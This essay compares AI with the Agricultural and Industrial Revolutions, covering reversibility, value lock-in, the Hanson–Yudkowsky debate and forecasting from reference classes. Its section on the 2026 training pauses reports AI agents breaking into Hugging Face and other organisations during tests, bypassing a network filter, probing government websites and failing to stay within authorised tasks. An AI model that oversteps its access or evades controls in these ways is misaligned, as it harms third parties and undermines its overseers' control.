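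Even these wage gains overstate how much workers' lives improved. Vickers and Ziebarth point out that people worked longer hours and moved to cities with higher death rates. They cite an estimate that burning coal accounted for a third of the additional deaths in 19th-century British cities.

Some workers lost much more than the average. Power looms could produce 10 to 20 times as much cloth as a weaver at home. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the average pay of handloom weavers in the English cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820, before adjusting for prices. A generation earlier, displaced spinners had been able to take up weaving, but the new looms created few jobs for displaced weavers.

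In 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people. Protest changed how people lived with industry. Parliament later gave industrial cities seats, limited child labour in factories and removed tariffs that had kept food expensive, but it did not remove the machines, and industry continued to grow. Vickers and Ziebarth report that even writers who disliked the changes generally conceded that they could not stop them.

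People have abandoned harmful practices that once seemed permanent. Lenton and Scheffer cite the transatlantic slave trade, which ended within a few decades despite the money at stake, and foot-binding in China, which lasted about a millennium and ended within a generation. In both cases, people had campaigned for a long time before that with little apparent success. A society could similarly ban some uses of AI without giving up AI.

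### What would make AI hard to give up?

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them at very little cost. Once a developer or a thief publishes them, the developer cannot recall the copies. Farmers had to sow wheat every year to keep it, but a model can sit unused on a disk for decades and still work if someone has suitable hardware.

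Hardware is easier to control than copies of a model. A model cannot run without chips and electricity, and large data centres are expensive and hard to hide. Governments could therefore stop most use of the largest models without finding every copy, if they agreed to. This will become harder as chips improve, because people will need fewer of them to run a given model.

Dependence on AI would work a little like the population ratchet. Suppose that an insurer's 100 clerks process 1,000 claims a day. The insurer then buys an AI system that lets ten clerks handle 5,000. If the system had to be switched off, the insurer would need 500 clerks to do the same work. If that happened within a year of the purchase, it might rehire some of its old staff. After twenty years, most of them would have retired, and few young people would have learned the job.

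This dependence is still limited. Most people who use chatbots learned their work without them and could go back without much difficulty. Losing skills would be more serious in work where a mistake can kill and training takes many years, such as surgery or running a power grid. Organisations could slow the loss by having people practise without AI, but this would reduce the savings that made AI attractive.

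Competition could keep AI in use even if most people wanted to give it up. A firm that stopped using AI would have higher costs than its rivals, and an army that stopped might expect to lose. As with industry, an agreement to stop would have to cover all the main competitors. AI may be easier to give up than farming or industry in one respect, because it has not increased the human population. Giving it up would make people poorer, but would not necessarily kill them unless food supplies or hospitals had come to depend on it.

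### Could AI preserve one set of values for good?

Farming and industry fixed ways of producing things but left room for very different governments and beliefs. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI, by contrast, could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Past institutions have changed partly because their members died and their successors wanted different things. An exact copy of an AI system can be stored and used to restore it whenever its values appear to drift. An AI system can also judge new situations, which a written constitution cannot do. If such systems also had far more military and economic power than anyone else, no outsider could overthrow them.

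Exact storage is the easiest part to defend. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between inspections. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million, and with five copies to about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. That is reasonable for damaged disks, but identical AI systems could all make the same mistake, which a majority vote would not correct.

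Storing a goal is also different from interpreting it. The instruction to "protect freedom" could be copied perfectly and still mean something unexpected in a world its writers had not imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors answer that the institution could consult a stored mind that resembled its founders. This helps only if developers can build a system that reliably has the intended values, which they do not yet know how to do.

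The need for overwhelming power is another obstacle to lock-in. Lenton and Scheffer note that very large states in the past were often short-lived because their elites fought over shrinking resources. AI systems with identical goals might avoid such struggles, so this history does not refute the argument. But someone would first have to gain control over rival states or persuade them to join, and people would have good reason to resist. The argument makes lasting lock-in look technically possible if AGI arrives, but it gives much less reason to think lock-in is likely.

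### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies have already interrupted their own work because of safety problems. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

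Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools such as web browsers. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because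 the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

| What the company stopped | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, August | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, summer | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: broader work on its most capable models, September | No restart announced |
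| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop training at short notice, even when it has expensive chips ready to use, but much weaker evidence that people could give up AI. The companies delayed future models but kept the weights of their existing ones. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. The later pause is a better test because it is broader and has no announced end date, but it was less than two weeks old on 7 October.

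Competitors also continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, two days after the incident that Press Trust of India describes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, so competition had not made stopping impossible. But a company that accepts a few weeks' delay may still refuse to stop for years while its rivals continue.

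The heads of both companies have since called for the industry to slow down together. In September, ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to coordinate the pace of development. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

In Lenton and Scheffer's account of farming, the pauses would be like a community leaving a new field unplanted while wild food is still plentiful. A harder test would be for a government to switch off a system that its hospitals or armed forces relied on while other countries kept theirs running.

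## How much can two past cases prove?

Anyone who uses the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions to judge how quickly AI could change the economy, or whether people could undo the change, assumes that AI resembles those revolutions in the ways that matter. Two past cases are too few to test this assumption statistically. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the assumption in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson preferred to forecast from the record of past transitions, while Yudkowsky preferred to forecast from the causes at work in the new case.

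### Past records or present causes?

Hanson relied on a distinction that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993. An inside view starts from the details of the case at hand, while an outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes some of the evidence that outside views work better. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they told researchers they had finished similar work in the past.

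Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, applied this lesson to AI. Detailed stories about the future go wrong because small errors accumulate. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only a 35% chance of being right. He therefore looked at past jumps in growth and concluded that the next one would take a few years at most. He also expected people to argue that AI was an exception, as they had with internet companies during the dotcom boom.

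Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, replied that outside views work for tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, such as a student's next essay. He thought people could draw only loose conclusions about something new with different causes, and only where the evidence strongly favoured one side. His main example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend. If minds that thought a million times faster took over their work, he would expect chips to improve faster, but would not say by how much.

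Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this argument to one by the economist Robert Lucas, that a pattern can break when someone changes what produces it. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, Hanson's growth rates come from economies in which people did all the inventing, so they might not hold once machines do it.

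This is a good reason to expect the pattern to change, but a poor way to estimate by how much, because experiments and factories could become bottlenecks.

Hanson also argued that theories are easy to invent, so people should first test them on familiar cases. He pointed out that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. Yudkowsky later conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many ways. But Hanson's approach has some of the same weakness. Economists have tested concepts such as capital and productivity on many countries, but the set of transitions from animal brains to industry is Hanson's own and has only four members.

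Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the historical record than their argument suggests. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that they agreed long-term trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". He told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series of growth eras would not continue. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single AI system might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson thought this less than 1% likely, and understood Yudkowsky to think it more than 10% likely.

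Hanson also thought copies of human brains would probably come first, while Yudkowsky expected AI that people program directly. The leading AI systems of 2026 fit neither description well, because they are neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

### Which past cases is AI like?

A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. People who agree to take an outside view can still choose very different classes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's Law. A commenter called taw grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, a short essay whose author admits it is not careful work, compares computers to the steam engine and AI to the assembly line.

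| Cases placed beside AI | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| Farming and industry | World output eventually doubles every week to month |
| Electricity and computers | Productivity rises after years or decades of reorganisation, and growth stays within its modern range |
| The assembly line | People quickly become richer and move into new kinds of jobs |
| Moore's Law | Computing keeps improving at its old pace |
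| Beliefs in a new world | Nothing unusual happens |
| The origin of life and of human design | A break so large that earlier trends are no guide |

Yudkowsky would choose the class in the last row if he had to, but he would rather not reason from reference classes. He calls the problem "reference class tennis". In his view, having many "obvious" classes to choose from is a sign that the new case is too different from the old ones. He admits that people also disagree about causes, but they can break a causal claim into parts and check each part against evidence.

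Hanson replied that he had never meant to end the discussion with one projection. He described inside and outside views as ends of a continuum and thought the important question was how well people had tested the concepts they used.

The choice between the first two rows shows why a class cannot replace an argument about causes. One person might group AI with farming because both could greatly increase the number of workers. Another might group it with electricity because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. The first person assumes that AI will replace people and the second that it will mostly assist them, which is the disagreement the historical cases were supposed to help settle.

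In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky similarly objected that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he accepted that farming was a watershed but said it interested him and Hanson for different reasons.

### How the unit of counting changes the answer

If AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry, the next question is how often such transitions happen. There have been two since 10,000 BC, but the rate depends on the denominator. The table uses De Long's figures and assumes that transitions occur at random, at a constant average rate per unit of the denominator.

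| What one counts | Total since 10,000 BC | Average wait at today's pace | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12,000 | 6,000 years | Under 2% |
| Doublings of world output | 16 | About 188 years, at 3% growth | 41% |
| Years lived by all people combined | About 1.5 trillion | About 94 years, with 8 billion people | About 65% |

Two transitions in 16 doublings is an average of one every eight doublings, and eight doublings take about 188 years at 3% annual growth. The last row is rough because its figures are interpolated between sparse population estimates.

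All three rows describe the same history in different units. Counting calendar years makes sense if the chance of a transition doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Counting doublings fits Hanson's suggestion that a new growth era needs a large enough economy to start in. Counting years of life fits Kremer's theory, in which each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Choosing a unit therefore requires some view of what causes transitions, as Yudkowsky argued.

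Even once the unit is fixed, two events leave much uncertainty. A standard statistical method gives a 95% range of about 6% to 85% around the 41% figure.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found that the unit mattered for forecasts of AGI too. He asked in 2021 how likely AGI was by 2036, given only how much effort people had put into AI and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. In one version, each year since 1956 counts as an attempt. The first attempt has a 1 in 300 chance of success, and the chance falls as failures accumulate. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

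*m* / (299 + *n* + *m*).

With 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 more years to go, this gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%. The estimate rose to 8% when Davidson counted researchers' work instead of years, and to 15% when he counted computing. Research and computing were both growing quickly, so the next 16 years would add a large amount relative to all the effort so far.

Davidson chose the figure of 1 in 300 partly by considering reference classes, such as technologies that transformed work and society. A reader of *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson answers that the method doesn't require literal, separate trials, because his results depend mainly on the inputs. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the results depend heavily on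 his judgment in choosing those inputs. He intended the results as a starting point for people to adjust using evidence about AI itself, and there is much more of that evidence now than in 2021.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

Davidson also makes a simpler argument that doesn't require a theory of growth or a unit of counting. Growth has sped up greatly in the past, and nobody can be sure they understand why, so it would be strange to rule out another acceleration, even though income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year for about 150 years.

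That steady period does little to rule out another acceleration. Suppose that growth had a 1% chance each year of speeding up for good. There would still be a 22% chance of 150 years without an acceleration, and the chance of one between now and 2100 would be just over half. But we would also expect a steady period if growth could never speed up again, so it does not show that an acceleration is likely.

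The argument assumes very little about history. Even Garfinkel, who doubts that growth was accelerating before industrialisation, agrees that it rose around the Industrial Revolution. But because the argument assumes so little, it supports only a weak conclusion. A rise in growth from 3% to 5% would be another acceleration, but it would fall far short of Davidson's 30% and might have nothing to do with AI. Someone could accept the argument and put the chance of explosive growth this century at 1% or at 40%.

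Davidson gives more weight to recent steady growth when forecasting the near future, because the data on it are better, and increasing weight to the long record of acceleration when forecasting further ahead. Based on these two trends alone, he would not confidently predict explosive growth by 2100 or confidently rule it out. His argument is strongest against someone who assumes that growth must stay at 3%.

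### Selection, dependence and definition

People compare AI with farming and steam because their effects were so large. Estimating how often a promising technology has effects that large also requires counting the ones with smaller effects, such as printing, gunpowder and electricity. If historians listed 25 technologies that seemed as important in their time as AI does now, and two of them had started new eras of growth, the starting probability for AI would be 8%. A longer list would lower that probability, and there is no agreed list.

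Starting the count in 10,000 BC also raises the apparent rate of transitions, because that is roughly when farming began. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* puts human existence at between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". Two transitions over that time would give a rate of 0.4% to 0.004% per century, compared with 1.7% when the count starts with farming.

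The two cases are not independent either. Farming fed the factory workers and had already made the society where industry began populous. Farming provides better evidence because people developed it separately in several parts of the world. Industrialisation began in Britain and spread from there, so there is only one original case. The Americas had farms and cities by 1500 but had not industrialised, which suggests that farming does not lead to industry on any fixed schedule.

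Industry supplies the chips and electricity that AI needs, which could make a third transition more likely. But this argument rests on a causal link between industry and AI, so it would be just as strong if farming had never changed the growth rate. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two stages of a single history, and we can't tell from them whether there will be a third.

Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the two revolutions, so the claim that it will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution is true by definition. If AI added only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, people would conclude that it had not been transformative.

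Yudkowsky noticed that reference classes can become circular in the same way. If AI speeds up the whole economy, people will say afterwards that it resembled farming. If one system suddenly takes over, they will compare it to the origin of life, and if nothing happens, to a failed prophecy. Whichever comparison they choose will look obvious then, but nobody can use it before the outcome is known.

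The definition of transformative AI doesn't include speed or reversibility, so it is an open question whether AI would resemble the earlier changes in those respects. Similar size is weak evidence of similar speed, because output grew by comparable factors in the farming and industrial eras but far faster in the industrial era.

### What the comparison is still good for

The historical record shows that large accelerations are possible. Someone in 1700 could have pointed to thousands of years of slow growth and concluded that output would never double within a lifetime. World output has since doubled in less than 25 years. This is good evidence against the claim that growth cannot change much, but it does not show that growth of 30% a year is possible.

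Past cases can also suggest mechanisms to look for. Hanson observed that with each transition, the first groups to adopt the new mode of growth have gained a smaller advantage over others. Britain, for example, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first. He suggested this was because people had become better at sharing information and economies had come to depend more on each other. He therefore expected AI to bring only moderate inequality between early adopters and everyone else.

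A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* replied that rivals could easily copy farming and industrial methods, whereas a developer can keep its AI code on a private server. People can test this objection without settling which class AI belongs to. Hanson's reason still applies if competitors soon build equally good systems or if developers publish their models, but not if one developer keeps a long lead.

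History can also help test claims that seem too confident. Karnofsky uses it to decide how much evidence a forecast needs, not as his main forecast. In 2021 he gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, partly because of AI. A century picked at random would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, so anyone starting from that figure would need very strong evidence to accept his claim. He also put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds, while Davidson's method gives 20% for AGI by then. Compared with that 20%, his forecast is bold but not extraordinary. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff similarly uses reference classes to set starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe, while accepting that superhuman AI has no real precedent.

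The same check applies to growth forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of another great acceleration this century at one in a thousand should explain why counting by doublings or by years of life is wrong. If they instead expect output to double every two weeks, they should explain how so few past transitions could determine such an exact figure. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Hanson's forecast, though he expected AI to have a larger effect than Hanson did.
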